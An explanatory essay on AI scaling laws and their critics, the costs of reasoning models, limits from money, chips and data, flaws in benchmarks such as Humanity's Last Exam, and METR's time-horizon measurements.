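*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the Chinchilla formula as the sum of an irreducible loss, a term that shrinks as the model grows and a term that shrinks as the data grow. The irreducible loss exists because nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. Total loss falls slowly partly because much of it is irreducible, and this changes the meaning of the millionfold figure. With both exponents at about 0.35, multiplying both parameters and data by seven roughly halves the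 avoidable error and takes only about 50 times the computing.

### Why both camps cite the same curve

In *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord notes that if accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, Kaplan's formula implies that the computing required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists rarely consider a method practical if the computing it needs grows faster than about the third power. GPT-3 took roughly 70 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 roughly 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord observes that in other areas of life people would expect 70 times the resources to bring a visible improvement, and would think an approach that kept needing such increases was going badly.

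Promoters were more impressed by the curve's regularity, which let a company estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it. In 2020 the largest training runs were also cheap enough that a rich company could spend thousands of times more on one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the computing used in leading training runs has since grown about fivefold a year. At that rate a millionfold increase takes less than nine years. Ord therefore accepts that progress per year has been impressive, but thinks progress per dollar has been poor.

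Rising costs need not stop AI companies from scaling up if the value of their products rises as fast. OpenAI has published charts in which its computing and its revenue both triple every year, and it presents the growth in computing as a cause of the growth in revenue. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord doubts this explanation because revenue depends on competitors, prices and how many customers are left to win, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if it rose in exact proportion to computing. He thinks it more likely that growing revenue determines how much computing OpenAI can afford. Under either explanation, customers were paying for the product, and the loss formula alone could not have predicted that.

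### From prediction error to useful ability

Customers want working programs and correct answers, and the loss measures neither. However, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) found that performance on practical tasks also improves predictably with scale. The size of an improvement still depends on the unit used to measure it. In Ord's example, a millionfold increase in computing halves the loss, from 6 to 3, and raises the probability that the model typically gives to the right token about twentyfold, from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 20.

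Researchers also disagree about whether abilities appear suddenly as models grow. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did well, and called these abilities "emergent". Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose a test asks for ten-digit answers and gives credit only when every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time will score 0.1%. At 80% accuracy per digit it will score 11%, at 95% it will score 60%, and at 99% it will score 90%. The score stays near zero and then rises steeply, even if accuracy per digit improves gradually. Giving credit for each correct digit would show the gradual improvement.

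This explains the jumps, but they matter just as much to users. A payroll program with one wrong line can pay everyone the wrong amount, so all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. The explanation helps forecasters more, because they can use partial scores to anticipate an ability if they know in advance which score to watch.

Errors compound in a similar way over long tasks. Ord has suggested a simple model in which an AI agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. An agent that completes half of its 70-minute tasks would then complete 99% of its one-minute tasks. Halving its failure rate would let it manage tasks twice as long at the same success rate. Ord now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate declines as a task goes on, so the model is only approximate. But it shows how modest improvements in reliability can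 greatly increase the amount of work people can hand over.

### Did scaling hit a wall?

In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Gary Marcus argued that getting better at predicting words is not the same as understanding them. He added that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, like Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips. He thought diminishing returns might already have begun, because research at DeepMind and elsewhere had found that larger models were faltering on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He proposed combining neural networks with the explicit rules that ordinary software uses. In a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that creates a new dungeon each time it is played, a program built entirely on such rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

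Marcus wrote almost three years later that he had published the essay too soon. He said its key claim was that "pure scaling", meaning more data and computing for the same kind of model, would not lead to human-level AI. The original essay did argue this, but it also suggested that the limits might already be in sight. That suggestion was a poor guide to the next year, as GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and was plainly better than GPT-3. The claim about pure scaling is still open and may never get a clean test, because developers no longer rely on pure scaling.

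Stronger evidence of a stall came in November 2024, when The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. That month, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from pretraining had levelled off. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to wide disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI itself thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

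However, a modest improvement was roughly what the scaling law predicted. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about 70 times as much as the one before. On Kaplan's curve, a tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11% and a seventyfold increase cuts it by 19%. The disappointment was evidence that an improvement of this size was no longer worth the price, especially when a smaller model with better training could match it.

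When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users thought it was a smaller advance than its name implied. Sceptics took this as confirmation that scaling had failed, although GPT-5 was not a test of scaling. According to Transformer, continuing the usual pattern of increases would have required about 10²⁷ operations of pretraining, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 had. Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to concentrate on post-training, which includes reinforcement learning. It expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once the company had worked out how to scale post-training.

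Much larger models followed. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates model sizes from outside the companies, puts GPT-5 at perhaps 600 billion parameters and the leading models of September 2026 at 10 to 20 trillion. He thinks model sizes will probably never again grow as fast as they did in the year between. His figures are guesses, since the companies keep the real ones secret. If they are even roughly right, the apparent end of scaling in 2025 was partly a pause while developers made cheaper improvements by other means.

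### The cost of the new gains

Those cheaper gains came from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and from letting models write much more before they replied. OpenAI introduced the combination with its model o1 in September 2024. In OpenAI's charts, o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong school pupils rises in a straight line with the computing used in training and with the computing used to answer. But the computing axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computing by the same factor.

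To separate the effects of better training and longer answers, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model that he assumed it was built from, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025). He estimated how Sonnet 3.7 would score if its answers were no longer than the earlier model's. He credited any gain that remained at this length to better training, and the rest to longer answers.

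| Benchmark | Gain from training, in percentage points | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers were up to 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once, but it pays for a longer answer every time someone asks a question. In an extreme case that Ord described in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 wrote as much text as the whole *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to solve a puzzle that his ten-year-old could do in a couple of minutes. Training still matters, because it taught the model to use a long answer productively.

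Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), argues that further gains from reinforcement learning will also require steep increases in computing. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in computing at answer time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord estimates, more roughly, that a gain equivalent to one GPT generation would take a millionfold increase.

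Developers could afford the early increases in reinforcement learning because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning accounts for 1% of a model's training cost, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. If it already accounts for half, as xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, a tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap increase after GPT-5.

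Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the costs last. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% accuracy in April 2025. Eight months later, a newer one needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much, even though each token was more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability usually falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year. A job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it might cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI also notes that Ord drew his slopes from a few points on charts whose axes had no numbers, and that in other experiments a better training method more than doubled the slope.

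Ord's evidence on AI agents is weaker. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), he used a chart from the evaluator METR to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced. His estimates ranged from 40 cents, for two models at their most economical, to $350, for o3 at the limit of its ability. A human engineer costs about $120 an hour by comparison. He found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, but warned that the prices for OpenAI's models might be too high.

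Critics who went through METR's records of individual runs found no such rise, and they have the better evidence on this point. Ord had divided the maximum budget for any task by the length of a typical one, so a few expensive long tasks inflated the hourly rate. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of only $1.29. Across successive models, successful work at the limit of their ability cost around 3% of what a person would charge. The critics looked mainly at successful runs, so their figure may somewhat understate the models' costs, but including the failures did not produce an upward trend either.

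Ord's forecast for the whole field is milder than his cost figures might suggest. In February 2026 he wrote that the boost scaling gives AI progress would roughly halve, and he expected an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later. The rapid gains of 2026 therefore do not refute his forecast. But because larger pretraining runs have since resumed, those gains count against his October 2025 suggestion that developers might have lost the ability to turn more computing into more intelligence.

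### Money, chips, power and data

Most limits on further scaling eventually become financial. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world output. This spending already consumes most of the operating profits of the big technology companies funding it.

The leading developers still have some room to grow faster than the industry. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the computing power of the world's working AI chips. If their computing power quadruples every year while the world's triples, a 20% share becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they can keep up that pace only if the whole industry more than doubles its spending every year. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8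 trillion in 2030, or about 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

So far the spending has continued. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But in October, Hoffman (2026) reported in *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* that fear and exasperation were growing among the lenders financing the boom.

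Physical shortages could slow the expansion even if funding continues. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes shortages of memory and of chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a usable part. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reports that research firms at an industry forum in October also named power supply, grid connections, construction speed and immature technology as obstacles. These problems can delay a data centre by months or years, but none of them permanently limits expansion.

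Text is harder to expand. If model size and training data should grow in proportion, a hundredfold increase in pretraining computing requires ten times as much text, and Ord expects developers to run short of good text. Higher quality can partly make up for a smaller quantity. *Chinchilla Scaling* cites a study in which models trained on higher-quality data did best with fewer tokens per parameter.

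Developers have also scaled up by training for longer, which has provided about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months do not make economic sense, because better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. It also estimates that the leading runs will reach that length around 2027. Developers would then need to buy chips faster to keep the same rate of growth.

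### Would slower inputs mean slower progress?

Slower growth in computing would probably slow AI progress, but not in proportion. Ord reports Epoch AI's estimates that computing grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. Together, these are equivalent to a twelvefold annual increase in computing. If ability rises by the same amount each time this combined figure doubles, then slowing the growth in computing from fourfold to twofold a year would make progress about 28% slower, because the combined figure would grow sixfold instead of twelvefold. If computing stopped growing altogether, progress would be about 56% slower.

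The calculation treats algorithms and computing as independent, although researchers need computing for their experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of released models, while much of the rest went to experiments. A shortage of computing would therefore also slow the search for better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which its author calls a quick non-expert survey, gives another reason for caution. It estimates that changes to the core learning method since 2018 account for the transformer and perhaps a further tenfold gain. A threefold gain every year for seven years would multiply to more than two thousandfold, so most of that gain would have to come from elsewhere, such as better training data. However, researchers assisted by AI could find improvements faster than people working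 alone.

A slowdown in spending would also take time to slow AI progress. A company that buys 100,000 chips a year has 200,000 after two years, even if its spending stays flat. Newer chips do more for the same price, and developers can keep training better models with the computing power they already have. For these reasons, Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" in 2029, even if the leading developers' computing power grows more slowly.

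The poor returns that sceptics point to could also mean there is a lot of room for improvement. People become intelligent without reading anything close to the whole internet, so Ord thinks there may be ways of learning that scale far better. If someone finds one, the industry will already have the data centres to use it at very large scale.

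## Do rising benchmark scores show rising ability?

Most of the gains described so far are on benchmarks, so a sceptic can accept all the figures and still doubt that the models have become much more able. Humanity's Last Exam is a useful case for testing this doubt because scores on it have risen from almost zero to about 75% in less than two years, and critics have examined its questions closely.

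The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI created Humanity's Last Exam because leading models were scoring above 90% on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists in 50 countries contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The exam has 2,500 questions on more than 100 subjects, meant to be too specialised for anyone to answer with a quick web search. The paper that introduced it, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), reported that the best model got 8% right. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, which for tests like this usually means web search and the ability to run code.

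### Answers already in the training data

Contamination is hard to avoid because most benchmarks are on the web, and lecture notes and blog posts repeat the questions, often with solutions. Developers try to remove test questions from the training data by searching for long runs of matching words, but this method misses reworded copies.

Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, used a test that doesn't require access to it. They took MMLU questions, discarding those with yes-or-no options or with options that resembled each other. They then hid one wrong option in each question, showed the model everything else, including which answer was correct, and asked it to fill in the missing option. Knowing the subject is little help in guessing which wrong answers an examiner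 made up.

When one wrong option was hidden in MMLU questions, ChatGPT reproduced it word for word 52% of the time and GPT-4 57%. For a question about which of four options was not a "nonstate actor" threatening the United States, ChatGPT was told that the answer was China and correctly supplied "Drug traffickers" as the missing option. The two models succeeded only 0 to 12% of the time on five other benchmarks, so they were not simply good at guessing. When the researchers trained ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, its success rate rose to nearly 100%.

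This is good evidence that the models had seen much of MMLU, but it does not show how much this raised their scores, since they might have answered the questions correctly anyway. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried to measure the benefit by rewording 100 MMLU questions. When a question described its subject indirectly instead of naming it, the average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. The indirect versions may simply have been harder to understand, though, and GPT-4o, which wrote them, did no worse on them. The study also reports that models had memorised 72.5% of the questions. That figure is too high because it counts any question in which a model could supply one missing word, which a fluent reader can often do from the context.

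Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds three to five percentage points to MMLU scores. They calculated this using a formula with a fixed multiplier, not by comparing scores on contaminated and clean questions. An effect of that size could reverse the order of two models scoring 88% and 90%, but it is small compared with a rise from 8% to 74%.

Web search creates another problem for Humanity's Last Exam, because a model may find an answer that it was supposed to work out. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns that search engines have indexed copies of the exam, as well as papers and blogs discussing it.

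### Training for the test and choosing what to publish

A developer can raise a score without using any of the test questions. SWE-bench, for example, is built from real bugs that programmers fixed in a small number of open-source Python projects. A developer can train its model on thousands of similar repairs. This makes the model better at such repairs, but its score then exaggerates how well it would do with another programming language or a less tidy project. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe this suspicion about SWE-bench and note that OpenAI later found contamination in leading models' results.

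Testing a model on new questions of the same kind can show how much its score depends on familiarity with the old ones. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote roughly 1,200 school arithmetic problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K, a popular benchmark. Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the leading models did about equally well on both sets.

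Companies also choose which results to publish. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released its Llama 4 models in 2025, later said that the results had been "fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI's results on FrontierMath, a mathematics test made by Epoch AI, raised another concern. Branford and Kraft recount that OpenAI had paid for the test's creation, that neither organisation disclosed this until OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, and that the promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. OpenAI announced a score of over 25%. When Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that went on sale the next spring, it got about 10%, so customers could not buy the performance that OpenAI had advertised. The two results came from different versions of the model and different amounts of computing, so the gap does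 not prove that OpenAI cheated.

Changing the test conditions, for example by allowing tools or leaving out the questions with images, affects a score much more than picking the luckiest of several results. In April 2025 the best score on the exam's text-only questions was 18.57%, give or take 1.57 points, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). With that margin of error, if a company tested ten equally good versions of a model and published only the best result, the published score would on average be at most 1.2 points too high.

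### Faulty questions

FutureHouse, a research organisation that develops AI for science, checked the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam against the published literature. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. AI World traces the errors to how the organisers chose questions. They accepted a question only if leading models got it wrong, and they told reviewers to spend no more than five minutes checking each explanation.

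Selecting questions that models get wrong also selects questions with mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions and 50 of them have wrong answers attached. If the models solve 80% of the sound questions, 190 sound questions remain, along with all 50 faulty ones. The selection alone has raised the share of faulty questions from 5% to 21%.

Two later reviews also found many errors. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. The answer to one about metal fatigue depended on whether the solver assumed a limit of one million or ten million cycles, both of which are standard. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 without changes, repaired 1,143 and could not settle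 the remaining 689. Some repairs concerned only the explanation. On the corrected exam, the average scores of eight models rose by 7 to 10 percentage points.

Faulty questions make models look less able than they are, whereas contamination makes them look more able. Faulty questions also limit how high a model can score by answering correctly. If 16% of the answer key is wrong, a model that makes no mistakes will score about 84%, and one that scores much higher has probably learned some of the wrong answers. If FutureHouse's 29% applied to the whole exam and every disputed answer were wrong, the limit would be 71%, which is below the 74.2% that Anthropic reported. Other subjects may have fewer errors, and a good solver may still give some of the "misleading" answers, so Anthropic's figure doesn't necessarily mean that the model had learned wrong answers.

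### Tests that run out of room

A saturated test can no longer measure progress. If one model scores 93% and a much better one scores 95%, the difference may depend on a handful of badly written questions. For this reason, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that independently tests AI models, removed the difficult science test GPQA Diamond from its main index in September 2026. Someone who had followed only that test might have concluded that models had stopped improving at science.

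Replacing a saturated test can make progress look faster than it is. Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions that the leading models of late 2024 got wrong, so those models were almost certain to do badly on it. A new model with the same overall ability but different gaps in its knowledge would have scored higher. Scores would therefore probably have risen somewhat at first even without any progress. This effect matters most at low scores and can't plausibly explain a score of 74%.

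### What a score stands for

A score can be accurate and still not measure what people think it measures. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks that looked at how their makers had defined the ability each was meant to test. More than half relied on a disputed definition or none, and slightly under half came without any argument or evidence that the test measured that ability.

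"Humanity's Last Exam" limits its claim fairly carefully, saying that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers. But a working scientist also has to decide which questions are worth asking and notice when an instrument's readings make no sense. The exam's name also suggests much more than the paper claims.

Branford and Kraft think commercial interests sustain such readings. A high rank on a popular benchmark brings a company customers, citations and public trust. The companies that gain most from making AI appear human-like also tend to know most about what it can do. Branford and Kraft therefore want people to be suspicious of claims of human-like reasoning, and they argue that many well-known benchmarks do little except mislead the public and make outsiders feel unqualified to take part.

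Companies have a real incentive to inflate their scores, which is a good reason to check their figures. But the incentive doesn't show whether a particular score is wrong, or by how much. It also makes progress look faster only if the incentive has grown over time. It probably has, as more money has entered the industry, but rival companies and outside testers also gain by exposing inflated results. Branford and Kraft concede that widespread deliberate misconduct is hard to prove. The Llama 4 and FrontierMath cases justify distrust of companies' own announcements, but they fall well short of showing that benchmarks are generally useless.

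### How testers have responded

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret. The current index from Artificial Analysis includes 657 unpublished tasks in simulated office software, such as updating customer records across several programs. Another is to use problems that nobody has solved, since a model can't have memorised a solution that did not yet exist. Results on new questions sometimes confirm the sceptics' suspicions. Reddy M and Karmakar note that when researchers rebuilt MMLU to exclude contaminated material, scores fell and some models changed rank.

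A model that had memorised the original answer key to Humanity's Last Exam should do worse after experts correct the key. Zhai and colleagues found that scores on questions with a faulty statement or answer instead rose by 30 to 40 percentage points after the repairs, so on many of them the models had been giving correct answers that were marked wrong. AI models helped to check the questions and suggest repairs, which may have pulled the new answers towards what models tend to say, although human experts made the final decisions. Most of the researchers work at Alibaba, which develops its own AI models.

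The exam's makers have also released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies that models take it without tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% this way in October 2026, so a model can score highly without looking up answers during the test. However, the questions are public, so they may still have been in a model's training data.

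Independent testing is the best answer to companies choosing which of their results to publish. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same instructions and normally counts only its first attempt at a question. This makes the comparison fairer, but it can't fix a bad question or remove an answer from a model's training data. Scores can also change because of how they are graded. When Artificial Analysis (2026) improved its grading in August 2026, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same.

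Comparing many benchmarks helps because memorising the answers to one won't help a model on the rest. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI, which each combine a different collection of tests into a single score, both had Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models. Leaks from any one benchmark could not easily explain this. But the tests are not fully independent. Developers train for many of the same kinds of task, and most benchmarks favour work with clear answers, so they could all exaggerate general ability in the same way.

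### The audit of August 2026

Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast when AI would reach certain milestones. He found that the public evidence was not good enough, so he audited that evidence instead, up to 12 August 2026. He collected 144 dated events, such as model releases, test results and corrections, for 62 AI systems. Of these systems, 35 were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, and the other 27 were closed. He then checked whether the records could be combined as forecasts require.

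Many forecasts assume that more training compute leads to greater ability. To test this, forecasters need measurements of both for the same systems. Costa paired estimates of training compute with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, but only seven of his 62 systems had both. None of the open-weight systems had a time horizon, and 19 of the 27 closed systems had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. Forecasters most want to know about these newest commercial models.

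Costa also found that revising a test can change the apparent speed of progress. METR updated its set of tasks, and seven systems had results on both versions. A doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to about a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, so progress across the same systems seems faster when measured on the newer tasks. The estimate is rough because there are so few systems, and the data are compatible with anything from just over a doubling to a 2.6-fold increase. He calculates that reliably detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

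His other main finding is that the results come from few independent sources. Of the 71 quantitative results in his record, 52 came from METR's programme. These share tasks, methods and possibly errors, so they are not 52 separate confirmations.

Costa chose his systems partly to suit the forecast he had planned, and he says his percentages describe his own sample. METR's share would be lower in a collection with more results from Artificial Analysis or Epoch AI. Companies also hold much better data than they publish. The audit is a strong argument against trusting a precise date obtained by extending a line through public scores. It is not evidence that models have stopped improving, and Costa does not think forecasting is impossible.

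### Why percentages mislead about speed

Even a perfect test can give a false impression of speed if people compare raw percentages. A rise from 2% to 4% looks trivial next to a rise from 10% to 20%, because one is two points and the other is ten. A better comparison uses the odds of a correct answer, which are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

odds = *p* / (1 − *p*)

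Measured by the odds of a correct answer, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 2% gets one question right for every 49 it gets wrong, and at 4% it gets one right for every 24 wrong, so its odds grow by a factor of 49/24, or 2.04. At 10% a model gets one right for every nine wrong, and at 20% one for every four, so its odds grow by a factor of 9/4, or 2.25.

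The use of odds comes from the theory of human exams. In a common model, the odds that a person answers a question correctly depend on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and each equal step in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor. Suppose an AI developer doubles the odds of a correct answer at regular intervals, starting from a score of 8%, on an exam whose questions are all equally hard.

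| Doublings of the odds | Score | Gain since the previous doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | |
| 1 | 14.8% | 6.8 points |
| 2 | 25.8% | 11.0 points |
| 3 | 41.0% | 15.2 points |
| 4 | 58.2% | 17.2 points |
| 5 | 73.6% | 15.4 points |
| 6 | 84.8% | 11.2 points |
| 7 | 91.8% | 7.0 points |

Progress is steady throughout, but the percentages seem to show it speeding up and then slowing down. Someone who saw only the first four doublings might conclude that AI progress was accelerating, while someone who saw only the last three might conclude that it was stalling.

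The rise on Humanity's Last Exam from 8% to 74.2% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 33, which is about five doublings in 22 months. This figure is rough because the later model had tools. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% without tools on HLE-Diamond, which would make the rise from 8% equal to 4.6 doublings, but HLE-Diamond is a different set of questions. The 8% may also be too low a starting point, because the organisers had picked questions that models failed. If the early models would have scored 16% on an unselected set of equally hard questions, the improvement shrinks by slightly more than one doubling. Faulty questions make the improvement look smaller than it was. If 16% of the questions were impossible to get right, 74.2% on the whole exam would mean 88% on the sound ones, and the improvement would be about six doublings.

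Costa's audit gives some evidence for using odds. He compared six systems on MMLU and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with more answer options. In raw percentages, the differences between systems were about 31% larger on the harder test, but on the odds scale they were almost the same on both. Six systems are too few to settle the matter, and another standard scale did nearly as well. The odds scale also doesn't measure usefulness. Raising a model's accuracy on a diagnostic task from 92% to 96% roughly doubles its odds of being right, which may be very useful to a hospital, or no use at all if doctors would still have to check every answer.

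### What a gain establishes

The leading models of late 2026 can answer far more difficult academic questions than those of early 2025. The distortions that researchers have measured are too small to explain a rise of 66 percentage points, and faulty questions have held scores down. A gain this large is strong evidence of greater ability at that kind of task, especially when similar improvements appear on other tests and in independent testing. Different tools, instructions or grading could produce a two-point gain, so a gain of that size in a company's own announcement is very weak evidence.

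A score of 74% does not mean that a model is three quarters of the way to human level, or nine times as able as a model that scores 8%. The exam also does not test whether a model can do a chemist's job, which includes planning experiments, noticing contaminated samples and recognising after six months that a project should be abandoned.

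## Are AI abilities growing exponentially?

A percentage score can't grow exponentially for long, because it stops at 100. METR therefore devised a measure with no upper limit, based on how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks an AI can complete. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Sceptics dispute both the measurements and the curve that METR fits to them.

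### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the first version, the shortest took a person about a second and the longest about 16 hours. A computer can check whether each result is right.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group times most of its tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

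Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. METR found a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's fitted chance of success rises to 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. The same curve gives it about a 26% chance on an eight-hour task.

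A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for the task, and the AI usually finishes several times faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each one. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seven months to less than four

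In March 2025, METR first reported that the time horizon of the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible speed-up in 2024, to a doubling every four months. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the long-run doubling time stayed about the same, at 196 days. On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours.

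The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. At one doubling every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. The measured figure of 27 hours is almost four times that. A rise from one hour to 27 in 20 months is one doubling every 4.2 months, which suggests slightly slower growth than METR's latest estimate. But the two measurements come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough.

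Small differences in the doubling time can change a forecast greatly. If the horizon is *h*₀ today and doubles every *d* months, then after *t* months it will be *h*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d*). The table starts from a horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon in November 2027 | Horizon in November 2028 | Reaches a working month | Reaches a working year |
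|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| 5 months | 140 hours | 750 hours | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 7 months | 90 hours | 290 hours | June 2028 | July 2030 |

After two years, the fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of more than nine. An error in the starting point matters much less. If the true horizon today is half of what METR reports, every date in the first row comes 3.6 months later.

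Forecasters have found the pace hard to judge even over a few months. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, because METR had just estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours by December on tasks like METR's. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is much closer to her January guess, although the newer tasks are harder.

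### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, whereas most jobs are messier. An employee has to work out what a client wants, remember why the last attempt failed, and decide when the result is good enough. METR acknowledges this and reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

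METR found similar exponential growth outside software, in tasks such as self-driving and operating a computer, though from very different levels and with weaker data. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, which is roughly in line with METR's. But it put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure.

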